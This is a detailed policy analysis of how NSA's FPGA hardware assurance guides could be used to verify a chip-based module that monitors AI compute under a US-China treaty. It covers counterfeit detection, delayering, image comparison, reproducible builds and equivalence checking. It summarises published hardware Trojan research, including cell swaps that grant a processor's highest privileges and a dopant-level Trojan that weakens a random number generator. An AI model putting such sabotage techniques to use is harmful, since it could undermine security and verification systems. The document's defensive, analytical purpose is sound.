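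An assurance level can also lapse, so NSA recommends a new review whenever the system, the supplier or the design software changes, or when someone discovers a new threat or vulnerability. Under a treaty, even a routine software fix could require both states to repeat their checks.

The guides also exclude threats to the confidentiality of the application design. NSA reasons that the program can load its design away from the factory, under its own supervision, and protect it with encryption and anti-tamper measures. This exclusion would matter little for a treaty module, whose design both states should know.

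The host would worry more about leaks from its data center. The guides would cover a leaking circuit that a saboteur hid in the module, since the threat catalog includes attacks that add "extraneous new behaviors", according to Roza's *NSA DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a summary of the catalog. But even without sabotage, the module could pass every check in the guides and still reveal too much, if the agreed reports were detailed enough for the inspecting state to work out the structure of the host's AI model. The checks are meant to show that the device does what its designers intended, so the two states would have to decide separately whether to accept the design.

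The guides also do not cover faults that nobody intended as an attack, such as those in worn-out chips that a dealer has relabeled and sold as new. NSA leaves these to ordinary reliability testing, although the inspections it recommends for malicious counterfeits also catch many relabeled parts. The distinction would matter more in a treaty, because when a module stops responding, the inspecting state cannot immediately tell whether the host disabled it or a bad chip failed. An innocent fault could then become a diplomatic dispute.

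### The guides since 2022, and how far programs follow them

Congress called for hardware assurance standards in its 2019 defense authorization act, according to Johnson. In July 2022, NSA defined three levels of assurance (LoA1 to LoA3) and listed nine guides it had written or planned to write, covering each level for FPGAs, custom chips and off-the-shelf parts. Four reports on FPGAs followed that December (NSA 2022). The LoA2 guide came out in February 2023 and the LoA3 guide in June. NSA updated the LoA1 guide and the threat catalog in May 2024, but its guidance page still lists the 2023 editions for the two higher levels.

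In January 2025, NSA published separate guidance on FPGA security. It describes the security features in commercial FPGAs, the disadvantages of each and how to use them. It also recommends procedures for the life of a device in the field, which is part of the period that the assurance guides omit, so a treaty designer would need to read both.

The two guides of August 2026 extend the framework to ASICs. ExecutiveGov reported that they deal with deliberate attacks during development and manufacture. According to Intelligence Community News, the threats include compromised design requirements and computer systems. These guides would matter if the two states chose an ASIC for their module. So far NSA has listed only the LoA1 guide for ASICs. After four years, its page shows four of the nine planned guides, and none for off-the-shelf parts.

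That pace may reflect a shortage of staff, though NSA may simply have put FPGAs first. Congress has shown some concern about JFAC's resources. In the 2013 law it asked for a strategy to fill gaps, and in the 2024 law, as reproduced by PolicyRisk, it made "the resourcing of adequate personnel" part of JFAC's duty to serve the whole department. JFAC is also responsible for assessing gaps in capability and recommending ways to close them, according to the Department of Defense's *Science and Technology (S&T) Program Protection* web page. These sources are not audits and don't show how large the gaps are.

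It is also hard to tell from the guides how many programs follow them. Johnson described assurance as the responsibility of the programs, which carry out the countermeasures themselves. Under NSA's rules, a device reaches LoA3 once the program has completed the measures against all ten threats, and the program keeps the records. JFAC's questions to LoA1 programs suggest it does not automatically know which FPGAs they use. China would have little reason to believe an American claim of LoA3 unless it could see the program's records and repeat the checks.

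## Checking that a chip is genuine and unaltered

When a program receives a batch of FPGAs, it needs to know whether they came from the vendor and whether anyone has altered them. NSA treats both questions under the counterfeit threat (TD 2), and it counts more kinds of chips as counterfeit at each higher level of assurance. At LoA1, a counterfeit is a copy from an unauthorized factory with malicious logic added. At LoA2, it can also be a chip from the vendor's own factory, if somebody tampered with the masks, wafers or packaging there. At LoA3, NSA adds chips that the authorized factory made from a stolen layout and sold under another product name, and chips that a saboteur made unreliable by interfering with manufacturing.

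In each case, an inspector can compare the suspect chip with a correct version of the design. This comparison would not reveal a flaw already in the vendor's design (TD 8).

### Identifiers

Many newer FPGAs contain a private key, a secret number that the chip can use in calculations but nobody can read. The vendor gives the buyer the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures made with the private key but not to make them. To test a chip, the buyer puts it in a socket and sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the buyer checks the signature with the public key. The buyer picks a new number for each test, so a counterfeiter cannot reuse a recorded answer. An ordinary serial number would not work because a counterfeiter could copy it from a genuine chip.

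The program must get the public keys from the vendor over an authenticated channel, not from the distributor that sold the chips. Otherwise a crooked distributor could supply fake chips and a matching list of keys.

The test does not damage the chip, and a defense program can repeat it years later, even remotely. NSA insists that the first test be local so that the program knows which chip is responding. Under a treaty, the inspecting state would have to worry about this throughout the module's life. If it tested a module from abroad, the host could forward the random number to a genuine chip in another room.

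Two rival states could both use the local test quite easily, since each could choose its own random numbers and check the signatures on its own computer. The difficulty is where the private keys come from, which NSA says a program must understand "in detail". If the vendor generated the keys and kept copies, anyone who obtained the copies could make an altered chip that passes the test. China would suspect an American vendor of giving copies to the US government and could not easily verify a denial. A chip that generates its own key would reduce this worry, though both states would then have to trust the circuit that generates the key.

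For an FPGA without a suitable key, NSA recommends a soft PUF (physically unclonable function), a circuit that the program loads into the chip. Manufacturing variations make the wires and transistors in each chip differ slightly in speed from those in any other. The circuit might, for example, compare pairs of identical signal paths and note which of each pair is faster. The results form an identifier that would be very hard to reproduce in another chip. The program records this identifier with the package's serial number and erases the circuit. Later it can reload the circuit and check whether the chip still gives the same identifier.

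A soft PUF cannot show that a chip was genuine when it arrived, so the program records the identifier immediately after validating the batch. The PUF then protects against a later swap, for instance while a contractor mounts the chips on circuit boards. It would be especially useful for a treaty module that has to be shipped abroad, because NSA's shipping rules rely on sealed packages and approved commercial carriers, and programs may use those carriers only within the United States and its territories.

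A soft PUF also doesn't require a vendor to supply a secret, so each state could record the identifiers itself. But NSA tells programs to keep the PUF's code in a Secret-level repository, presumably because an attacker who knew the circuit could try to design a chip that recognizes it and returns the expected answer. The two states could hardly keep the code secret from each other, because the host would want to examine any circuit that the inspecting state loaded into a module at its site.

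At LoA1, a program can either check a cryptographic identifier or physically inspect a sample. NSA accepts the identifier alone because the counterfeits at that level come from unauthorized factories, which do not have the keys. At LoA2 and above, an altered chip may have a valid key. If someone slips an eavesdropping chip into the package of a genuine FPGA, or adds a circuit to the die (the piece of silicon inside the package) during manufacture, the FPGA will still sign the random number correctly. NSA therefore always requires physical inspection at the two higher levels.

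### Physical inspection under AS6171

NSA takes its inspection methods from the *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), a commercial standard published by SAE International, an engineering standards organization. The standard is for electronic parts that a buyer cannot trace to the original manufacturer or has some other reason to doubt. Each type of test has its own numbered document, called a slash sheet.

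The inspector starts with the least destructive test and stops if the chip fails. The second sheet, SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection*, includes checks for new markings or a resurfaced package. Other sheets cover X-rays, acoustic microscopy (which uses sound waves to look inside the package), electrical tests and chemical analysis. The inspector also opens the package to look at the die. The test in Sheet 11 is the most destructive. A laboratory strips the die layer by layer, photographs each layer and compares the pictures with a golden sample (a chip or layout that it accepts as correct).

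Sheets 1 to 10 are enough at LoA1. LoA2 adds sheet 11, which does not require a program to examine the whole die. Ideally, the laboratory removes silicon from the back and photographs the four lowest layers, which contain the transistors and their first connections. If that is not possible, it can cut windows about 200 micrometers square that together cover at least 1% of the die, which means at least 25 windows on a die of 100 square millimeters. NSA recommends placing them over parts that would interest an attacker, such as the key storage, the cryptographic circuits and the logic that loads the configuration, but the laboratory would miss a Trojan anywhere else.

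At LoA3, the laboratory must delayer one entire chip. It should photograph every layer if its equipment allows, and otherwise the same four layers from the back. When a chip's features are too small for the best available methods, NSA tells the program to ask JFAC for guidance.

NSA's instructions are somewhat unclear about which chips need this treatment. For FPGAs with cryptographic identifiers, the list of steps names only sheets 2 and 3, although NSA says in the same guide that identifiers cannot reveal circuits added to the die. NSA also describes those two sheets as visual inspection and 3D X-ray, but sheet 3, by its title, covers X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements, and sheet 5 covers radiological tests. An American program can ask JFAC what it meant, but a treaty would have to specify each test, or a host that wanted a lighter inspection could exploit the ambiguity.

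A rival state could adopt most of AS6171 because its methods are commercial. According to a University of Maryland overview (Azarian 2022), the standard ties the amount of testing to the risk and relies on an outside body to accredit laboratories. That accreditation certifies a laboratory's training, methods and equipment. Unlike a US clearance, it does not certify loyalty. NSA adds the loyalty requirement itself. At LoA2 it accepts either cleared staff or an independent laboratory, but at LoA3 it requires staff with at least a Secret clearance.

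SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) is less reassuring about Trojans, because it is designed mainly to catch counterfeits made for profit. It includes a method for estimating how well a set of tests covers the known kinds of defect, but it excludes tampered devices from that estimate. A treaty partner could therefore learn very little about sabotage from a good score.

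### Who supplies the golden sample

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) states that interpreting the pictures becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline. As a baseline, NSA accepts either the vendor's layout file or an exemplar, which is a chip that the program assumes is good. The exemplar must come directly from the vendor at LoA3, but at LoA2 it can come from an authorized distributor, preferably not the one that sold the batch.

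The vendor's original layout is much better evidence than an exemplar. If someone altered the masks at the factory, the exemplar and the suspect chip may contain the same Trojan and match. Comparing either chip with the layout could reveal the change.

But for a treaty, the vendor would have to show two governments its complete layout, which is one of its most valuable secrets. It might refuse, or allow chips to be compared with the layout only on its own premises and computers, which would leave both states relying on the vendor's honesty. A more practical golden sample might be a set of chips that the two states bought separately, in different countries and over several years. If all of them matched, a recent or local alteration would be unlikely, though one in the original masks would remain possible. Neither state should supply the golden sample alone, because the other would suspect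 it of choosing one with the same Trojan as the chips being checked.

### How well image comparison works

The best public evidence comes from a 2023 trial by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The trial used four custom chips from successive generations, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometers. A red team made ten changes to each chip's layout files, and a blue team had to find them. Changing the files was cheaper than making sabotaged chips, and it produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout as changes made by a factory would.

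Each change involved a logic cell, a standard building block such as a gate. In each chip, four changes added cells where the layout showed only filler, and six replaced one cell with another. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip and photographed the cells with a scanning electron microscope. Its software searched areas that should have contained only filler for vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To find replacements, it compared each cell with a picture of another cell of the same type.

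The software found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replacements, or 37 of the 40 changes (92.5%). It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a low rate, but an analyst has to look at each alarm. Dust and debris affected 161 cells.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures with a different method. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and compared these with a typical pattern built from up to 50 examples of that cell type. The table shows how both methods did on the replaced cells.

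| Chip generation | Logic cells | Replacements found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replacements found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replacement, including the three the first method missed. It did worst on the 65-nanometer chip, where it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The two methods fail for different reasons, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them together.

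Neither result shows how a laboratory would do against a skilled attacker, because the red team chose its changes at random. Dorschel and colleagues looked for the changes an attacker would prefer. They scored pairs of cells by the share of vias that line up, so two OR gates with 12 of 16 vias aligned scored 0.75. Five pairs with different functions scored a perfect 1 in the 28-nanometer chip, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometer chips. The closest such pair in the 65-nanometer chip scored 0.97.

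Most of the lookalike cells are logical opposites. For example, some inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, look just like buffers from the back, though buffers pass the signal on unchanged. To show how an attacker could exploit this, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a sabotaged version of a small processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in the 65-nanometer version, gave every program the processor's highest privileges. Sharper pictures alone would probably not distinguish the matching cells, because their vias are in the same places.

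Designers can solve this problem by leaving out the lookalike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometer processor increased its area by only 0.013% and affected its timing by only 0.047%. An FPGA buyer cannot do this because the vendor has already designed the chip. Two states that designed their own ASIC could, which is one reason to use a custom chip for the treaty module.

The trial chips were also small. The blue team needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about five months to cover a die of 100 square millimeters. Large FPGAs are bigger, and the newest have features much smaller than 28 nanometers. Several microscopes could share the work, but a state with one modest laboratory would struggle to keep up with a rival with many.

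A rival could still reproduce this evidence, because Puschner and colleagues published their pictures, layouts and software. A laboratory in either state could run its own methods on the same data and show the other state how many changes it found.

### Trojans in the doping

An attacker can also leave the cells and wires in place and change the silicon itself. Chipmakers dope silicon with traces of other elements to create the positive and negative regions that make a transistor work. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping the two kinds of doping in parts of an inverter makes it output a constant 1, whatever its input. All the metal and polysilicon layers stay the same, and the researchers argued that ordinary optical inspection would miss the change, even with a golden chip for comparison.

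They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An attacker should have to guess among 2¹²⁸ possible outputs. The Trojan reduced this to 2ⁿ, where the attacker chooses n, by fixing some of the generator's internal memory at constant values. If n is 32, a computer can quickly search the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The sabotaged generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

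This attack would be effective against a treaty module, which would probably use random numbers to generate the key that signs its reports. If the host had planted the Trojan, it could work out the key and forge reports that the inspecting state would accept as genuine.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that a laboratory can see such changes after all (*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, 2014). They stripped a test chip down to its contact layer, where the metal meets the silicon, and imaged it with an electron microscope. Regions with different doping looked different, and the researchers could tell apart all four combinations of doping and underlying silicon. They estimated that this layer could require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

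NSA includes the contact layer in its list of layers for backside delayering, but its counterfeit inspection steps do not include taking images that reveal doping. Dorschel and colleagues expect such images to be costly and difficult to obtain at uniform quality across a whole die. Two states worried about this attack could limit the imaging to the random number generator and the circuits that handle keys, if they could agree on where these are on the chip.

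### Examining a chip without destroying it

Delayering destroys the chip, so it gives only indirect evidence about the chips used in modules. A laser technique could help. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) stopped the clock of a running FPGA, made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly, and scanned the back of the chip with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Transistors that are on reflect the light differently from those that are off, so the scan produces a map of the chip's state. An inspector can compare this with a map of a known good chip in the same state.

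The researchers tried their method on two 28-nanometer FPGAs and one 20-nanometer FPGA, and could detect small changes in the contents of lookup tables. On one of the 28-nanometer chips, they also detected changes in the wiring and two standard test Trojans, one of which added only six gates. The Trojans did not have to be active to be detected. An electron microscope would not have revealed these changes, because an FPGA's physical layout is the same whatever circuit is loaded into it. The researchers thought that their method should also detect dopant-level Trojans, but they could not test this.

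The method leaves the chip intact but requires changes to the board around it. The researchers had to remove capacitors from all three boards and supply power externally on two of them. They also pried the lid off one FPGA with a knife after cooling it in a household freezer. Two states could make the reference map together and each keep a copy, then examine the actual chip before installing it. The host would want this done before the module held any secrets, because researchers have also used the technique to read a key from a microcontroller's memory.

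### How many chips to open

For destructive tests, a program has to decide how many chips to sacrifice. Suppose that a lot of N chips contains K altered ones and the inspector picks n at random. If the tests always recognize an altered chip, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen chips are good. When the sample is small compared with the lot, 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ is a good approximation.

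If 25 chips in a lot of 500 are altered, an inspector who tests a sample of 45 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one by the approximation, or 91% by exact calculation. Testing a single chip gives only a 5% chance. If the lot contains only one altered chip, a sample of 45 gives a 9% chance of finding it, and the inspector would have to destroy 450 chips to reach 90%.

AS6171 takes its sampling plan from a US military specification for microcircuits and allows no failures, according to a document from PJLA, a laboratory accreditation body. If one chip looks suspect, the laboratory stops testing the lot. The customer can then have the laboratory continue, possibly testing a larger sample or the whole lot.

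LoA3's minimum of one fully delayered chip looks very weak beside these figures, but it makes sense if a saboteur altered the masks, which the factory uses to print the same pattern on every chip. Every chip in the lot would then have the Trojan, and delayering any one of them would reveal it, provided that the golden sample is sound. If the saboteur instead mixed 25 altered chips into a good lot, delayering one chip would miss them 95% of the time. The program would then depend on the less destructive tests, which it runs on more chips but which are poor at finding changes inside the die.

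The quality of the test matters as much as the size of the sample. If a laboratory recognizes an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 25 altered chips with a sample of 45 falls from about 0.90 to 0.68.

For a treaty, randomly assigning chips to modules would complement the sampling. Suppose the two states buy 500 chips and choose 20 at random to use in modules. Inspectors would probably miss a single altered chip, but it would have only a 4% chance of ending up in a module. To have a good chance of getting an altered chip into service, a saboteur would have to alter many, and the inspectors would then probably find one. Random assignment would not help against altered masks, so the states would still need to delayer at least one chip.

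### Checking the laboratory

All of these figures assume an honest laboratory. NSA describes how a dishonest one might cooperate with an insider at the program. The laboratory could discard the chips it received and report on a good chip instead, or it could do all the work and falsify the results.

The program's first defense is to control which chips the laboratory receives, because an insider could otherwise send only good ones. At LoA3, several independent parties can choose the chips and confirm that the same ones arrive, or one party can check the selection before shipping and several can check it on receipt. The program can also have an automated process choose the chips at random, and two states could each contribute to the random number. At LoA1, NSA accepts selection by cleared staff in a cleared facility as sufficient.

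The laboratory must return the remains of the chips and a detailed report. This gives the program some evidence that the laboratory did the work and used the right sample. The chips must be kept locked up, whoever does the inspection. A rival could easily take part in these steps, for example by adding its own lock to the storage cabinet.

NSA then gives programs a choice of further checks. One is to plant chips that the program knows are bad. If the laboratory's report does not mention them, the laboratory or the person who received its findings may be compromised. Planted chips would work well between rivals because each state could test the other's laboratory without judging the loyalty of its staff. However, a laboratory that recognized a crude fake could report it and still conceal a real Trojan, and a convincing fake might require a special production run. If the states had the vendor's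 layout, they could use the red team's cheaper method of changing a few cells in the copy they give the laboratory and checking whether it reports the mismatch. This works only if the laboratory does not have the original file.

The program can instead use two laboratories, an independent expert observer, or both. If it does the inspection itself, it can have two people verify the work, repeat the inspection independently, or both. NSA concedes that these measures make false reports harder but do not rule them out.

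Two laboratories in rival states would be unlikely to conspire, but they might disagree. If a Chinese laboratory reported a Trojan in its chip and an American laboratory found nothing in another chip from the same lot, nobody could repeat the Chinese examination, because it would have destroyed the chip. The Americans could study the pictures and whatever remained of the die, or delayer a third chip. A third chip would settle the dispute only if the supposed Trojan came from the masks, since otherwise the Chinese laboratory might have found the only altered chip in the lot.

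## Checking the design, the software tools and the loaded configuration

The design files need checking as much as the silicon does, because a genuine FPGA will run a sabotaged circuit if somebody loads one. Seven of NSA's ten threats (TD 3 to TD 7, TD 9 and TD 10) concern the path from source code to running board. Disagreements about a design are easier to settle than disagreements about a chip, because both sides can copy the files and examine them as often as they like, whereas two laboratories may never settle a disagreement about a chip that one of them has ground away.

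### Reading the source code

The ready-made blocks of HDL that programs buy may contain a Trojan (TD 5), so NSA tells programs to accept a block only as readable source code. Vendors sometimes encrypt or scramble their HDL to discourage copying, which prevents a proper review. The program also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the delivery, and compares it with the hash the vendor signed.

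Reviewers then have to look for Trojans in the code. Johnson listed a separate review process for each level of assurance. The LoA1 process calls for an engineering review of purchased blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases reports on protecting microelectronics from adversaries*. At LoA2, NSA wants two cleared people to review the block, unless JFAC has already reviewed the complete package. NSA also recommends Trojan detection tools but concedes that their results may not be perfect.

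LoA3 offers the same choice but makes earlier reviews much harder to reuse. A block that passed review at LoA1 or LoA2 needs a new review, and so does version 1.1 of a block whose version 1.0 passed at LoA3. NSA strongly recommends reviewing every block again, even one that another government program wrote. If a program reuses an earlier LoA3 review, it must keep a second copy of the report under a different signature, store it separately and check that the two copies agree. Programs cannot accept a review by an independent third party.

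Even good engineers find it hard to review a purchased block. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) points out that a large commercial block can have thousands of lines, only a few of which make up the Trojan. The engineers who add the block to a larger design typically know little about how it works inside, according to *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness*.

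Software can narrow the search for Trojans. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study for a German government cybersecurity agency, discusses code coverage analysis and formal verification, two methods of finding them before the hardware is made.

Code coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Suppose a Trojan in a treaty module stops the count when a certain 64-bit value appears in the traffic. If the instruction to stop is on its own line, ordinary tests will almost certainly never run that line, and the coverage report will list it as untested. NSA requires programs to document and review any such code. An attacker can keep the Trojan off this list by putting the trigger in a line that runs all the time. Programs must therefore also measure other kinds of coverage, including toggle coverage, which records whether each signal has switched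 both on and off. Toggle coverage would show a trigger signal that has never switched on, though an attacker who knows which measurements are used can try to design a Trojan that evades them. According to the 2018 paper, searching for code that never runs in simulation does not guarantee detection.

*Design for Assurance* (2023) adapted this approach to FPGAs. Its method identifies suspicious lookup tables by how they switch during testing, then uses formal proof to work out what would trigger the Trojan. Finally, it rewrites those tables so that the trigger no longer works, a repair that the owner of an ASIC could not make.

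Formal verification proves a statement about a design for every possible input, such as "the count never stops while data is flowing". But someone has to think of the right statement to prove. A proof that the count never stops would not reveal a circuit that leaks data through the timing of reports. *Analyzing Threats and Detecting Trojans Through Formal Analysis in a Semiconductor 3PIP* (2025) reports that choosing what to check is complicated and that engineers often do not approach it methodically.

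The program's own engineers could also plant a Trojan (TD 3). NSA's main defense is to ban any function that does not trace to an approved requirement, so a reviewer who finds an unexplained circuit need not prove it is malicious. Nobody may review their own code, and the test team must be separate from the design team. Because an insider might weaken the tests to hide a Trojan, the program keeps the tests under revision control, in a system that permanently records who changed each file and why. A second administrator maintains a backup of that system.

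Two rival states could quite easily review the same HDL source code, each at home with its own engineers and tools, and neither would need the other's clearances. NSA's refusal to accept outside reviews would suit both states, since neither would trust the other's review. A commercial vendor might refuse to show its source code to two governments, so the states would probably do better to write the whole design themselves. The design could be fairly small if the module only counts and reports.

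The reviewers might not report everything they find, however. If the inspecting state discovered a flaw that leaked the host's data, it would be tempted to exploit the flaw instead of reporting it. The host would therefore have to search for leaks itself, and the inspecting state would have to search for ways to falsify the count. A state with weaker engineers would be at a disadvantage, though it could hire outside experts.

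### Building the file twice

Once the reviewers have approved the HDL, the program must check that nobody has tampered with its copy of the vendor's software (TD 7). The simplest way is to compare the software's hash with the one the vendor signed. Programs must also block automatic updates and run the software in a protected computing environment. At LoA1, NSA requires further checks of the software only if the vendor's hash is missing or does not match. At LoA3, the program must also check what the software produces, for example by a reproducible build.

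To keep the two builds independent at LoA3, the program gets the software from at least two distributors and installs the copies on separate computers. A different administrator installs the second copy so that a single dishonest administrator can't tamper with both.

Both teams have to use the same HDL, software version, settings, purchased blocks and scripts, and usually the same operating system. A circuit can be arranged on an FPGA in an enormous number of workable ways, and a small change in the settings can lead the software to a different one. Two honest teams that used different software versions would probably get different files and learn nothing from comparing them. The teams compare unencrypted files, because encryption can make identical circuits look different. If they have to encrypt, both must use the same starting values.

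NSA also tells the teams to save the intermediate files. If the final files differ, the teams can use these to find the first step where their results diverged. For example, if the netlists match after synthesis but the placed circuits do not, the problem is in the place-and-route step. An American program would then ask the vendor and JFAC for help. Two rival states could instead repeat the disputed step together on a new computer, since they would not both accept JFAC as a referee.

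A small example shows what the comparison can and cannot detect. Suppose a treaty module should pause its count only when four service signals are all on, which happens when inspectors from both states are replacing a part. A single lookup table can hold this rule. With its outputs listed in order of input from 0000 to 1111, the table should contain fifteen 0s followed by a 1. To make the module also pause at 1010, a saboteur would change the eleventh entry from 0 to 1.

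| Situation | State A's file | State B's file | Do the files match each other? | Do they match the HDL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies of the software are sound | 0000000000000001 | 0000000000000001 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone doctored state A's copy | 0000000000100001 | 0000000000000001 | No | Only B's does |
| The vendor's official release has a Trojan | 0000000000100001 | 0000000000100001 | Yes | No |

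A hash check would also miss the last case, TD 10. The two states cannot solve this by using different software, because their files would then differ even if both were sound.

Despite this gap, matching builds are the strongest candidate for joint use among the checks in NSA's guides. Each state can work at home without revealing anything except the HDL, and can repeat the build years later if it becomes suspicious. Other countries could run the build too, which would make a false claim of a mismatch easy to expose. NSA also tells defense programs to use only publicly released software, never a special version. Under a treaty, this rule would make it harder for a vendor to secretly give one government a different copy.

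The practical obstacles are mostly mundane. Both states need licenses for the same version of the software, and export controls could make these hard to obtain. They would also have to preserve that version and its operating system for as long as the treaty lasts. Getting the files to match can be hard even for a willing company, as British examiners found with Huawei. NSA says FPGA vendors have already worked on reproducible builds and can supply instructions, but two states would be wise to rehearse the process before a treaty depends on it.

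After the files match, the agreed file still needs protection until it is loaded. At LoA3, the file and its hash go into isolated storage that opens only when two people authenticate. Under a treaty, each state could supply one of them. Each state could also keep its own copy of the hash and use it to check the file again just before loading.

### Proving that the file matches the HDL

NSA considers it impractical for a program to certify that a vendor's design software is free of Trojans. When the official release may be compromised (TD 10), the program therefore verifies the software's output through logical equivalence checking (LEC), which uses software to prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically.

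A typical checker first pairs up the memory elements in the two descriptions. It then compares the logic between them, one piece at a time. If f is the function in the HDL and g is the function in the configuration file, the checker looks for an input x for which

f(x) ≠ g(x).

For the sabotaged lookup table, the checker would report x = 1010 as a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, the checker proves that the two functions always agree. A person could check all sixteen combinations of four inputs by hand. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, but the checker works from the structure of the logic and does not normally have to try each one. It can therefore find a rare trigger that random testing would almost certainly miss.

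Logic equivalence checking (LEC) is harder for FPGAs because the configuration file's format is proprietary. A checker that cannot read the file can only check as far as the last readable netlist, which the suspect software wrote. A sophisticated Trojan in that software could write a netlist that matches the design and then a configuration file that does not.

Synthesis creates another problem, because the software rearranges the circuit to make it smaller or faster. It might merge two memory elements that always hold the same value, or move one to the other side of a gate. The checker then has trouble pairing the elements before and after synthesis. NSA recommends running LEC after each step, so that the checker handles fewer changes at once, and giving it a "hints file" to help match the difficult parts. Two states would need to read this file carefully, because an instruction to ignore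 part of the circuit could hide a Trojan. A wrong pairing should only make the proof fail.

The proof also has to cover more than the circuit's intended outputs. A saboteur could add a separate circuit that leaks data by varying the chip's power consumption, and the original functions would still be equivalent because no output described in the HDL would change. NSA therefore wants the program to confirm that the file contains no extra logic and that nobody has altered the chip's settings.

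These difficulties explain why NSA asks for LEC only "to the greatest extent possible". Researchers were still developing basic methods in 2021, when *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* set out to compare the original HDL with the low-level circuit that closed-source software produces. By 2023, according to NSA, commercial tools could help with the configuration formats of several device families, and other tools were emerging. The LoA3 guide, which NSA has not updated since, directs programs to JFAC for the tools' names and help using them, but a rival state would have to find its own tools.

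The two states could also use open-source software. Yosys performs synthesis and nextpnr does place and route, and anyone can read and compile the source code of both. Independent developers have also worked out the configuration formats of some Lattice FPGAs and much of the format of Xilinx's 7-Series, so each state could translate the configuration file for such a chip back into a netlist without the vendor's help. However, the open tools work best with small or older chips, while NSA recommends newer families because they have better security features and fix earlier vulnerabilities. The states might have to accept a chip with less built-in protection to get a configuration file they can both read.

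If the format is known, LEC would be nearly as easy to share as a reproducible build, and it would catch more. Each state could write its own checker, so a Trojan in the American checker would not affect the Chinese one. If the checkers disagreed, the one that found a difference could report the input that causes it, and both states could test that input.

### Assembling the board and loading the keys

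A sound configuration file is little use if the assembly plant loads a different one. Insiders at the plant could also swap the FPGA or steal the keys (TD 4). At LoA3, NSA therefore wants a separate team of cleared people to validate every board afterwards.

The program must send the configuration data directly to both the assembly plant and the validation team. If the validators got the data from the plant instead, a dishonest employee there could load an altered file onto the board and also give it to the validators as their reference, so the two would match. With separate deliveries, the employee would have to corrupt both.

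The validators compare the entire contents of the memory chip with the reference, including the part that the configuration file does not use. A 4-megabyte file in a 16-megabyte memory leaves room for three more files of the same size. Many FPGAs can switch to a file at another address, so an attacker could hide a second design in the empty space. To prevent this, the plant clears the memory before loading the file, and NSA recommends filling the unused part with known data.

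The team also traces the board's wiring around the FPGA and its memory, and checks the FPGA's identifier. Private keys go into the FPGA only after assembly, in a cleared facility. On some FPGAs, the validators can read a hash of the keys but not the keys themselves. The validators should also load test files to confirm that the chip accepts the right key and rejects wrong ones.

Most of this would work well between rivals, because the second state could supply the validation team. Each state would bring its own copy of the agreed file and its own equipment for reading the memory. The cleared facility would be harder to replace, since neither state would trust a building that the other controlled. They might have to use a site in a third country, with guards and cameras from both states.

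A malicious memory chip could still defeat the comparison by sending the correct file to the validators and a different one to the FPGA. The FPGA itself must therefore check the file at every load.

Many defense programs avoid assembly by buying a ready-made computer board with an FPGA. The program has no control over how the board was made (TD 9). NSA prefers that LoA3 programs have a defense supplier build the board instead. The program must also have an independent team study the circuit diagrams and check every board, including any settings that the manufacturer has stored in permanent memory. If that memory contains the manufacturer's code, the program must review the code too. NSA forbids using the board at LoA3 if the program cannot fully evaluate how the board loads the FPGA. Two states would probably find it simpler to design their own plain board, because a commercial board might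 have network ports and extra processors that the module did not need, and both states would have to examine them all.

### Checking the file each time it loads

Someone with access to a finished device could replace the file in its memory (TD 6). To guard against this, the program usually signs the approved file with a private key, and the FPGA checks the signature with the public key each time it loads the file. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails. An FPGA that keeps its configuration in permanent internal memory needs to check the signature only when it first receives the file.

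NSA warns that some organizations confuse authentication with encryption, partly because older FPGAs offered only encryption. Encryption hides the design but does not necessarily show who wrote it. For a treaty module, checking the design's signature would matter much more than keeping the design secret.

At LoA1, NSA also accepts some methods in which the FPGA and the program share a secret key, though it ranks them below public-key signatures. At LoA2 and LoA3, it requires public-key methods, in which the chip does not have to protect a secret. This matters even more under a treaty, because the host might have the module in its building for ten years. If the host extracted a shared secret, it could approve any file it liked, which it could not do with a public key.

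The program generates and stores its signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can sign files without releasing the key. Only people on an approved list may use it. Under a treaty, the parties would have to decide who controls this list, because whoever controls the key can load any design. Ideally, each state would keep its own key in its own security module, and the FPGA would require both signatures. Some FPGAs can store several keys, but a chip may accept a file signed with any one of them. The designers would then have to add a circuit that checks for the second signature and make sure that no file could load without passing through it.

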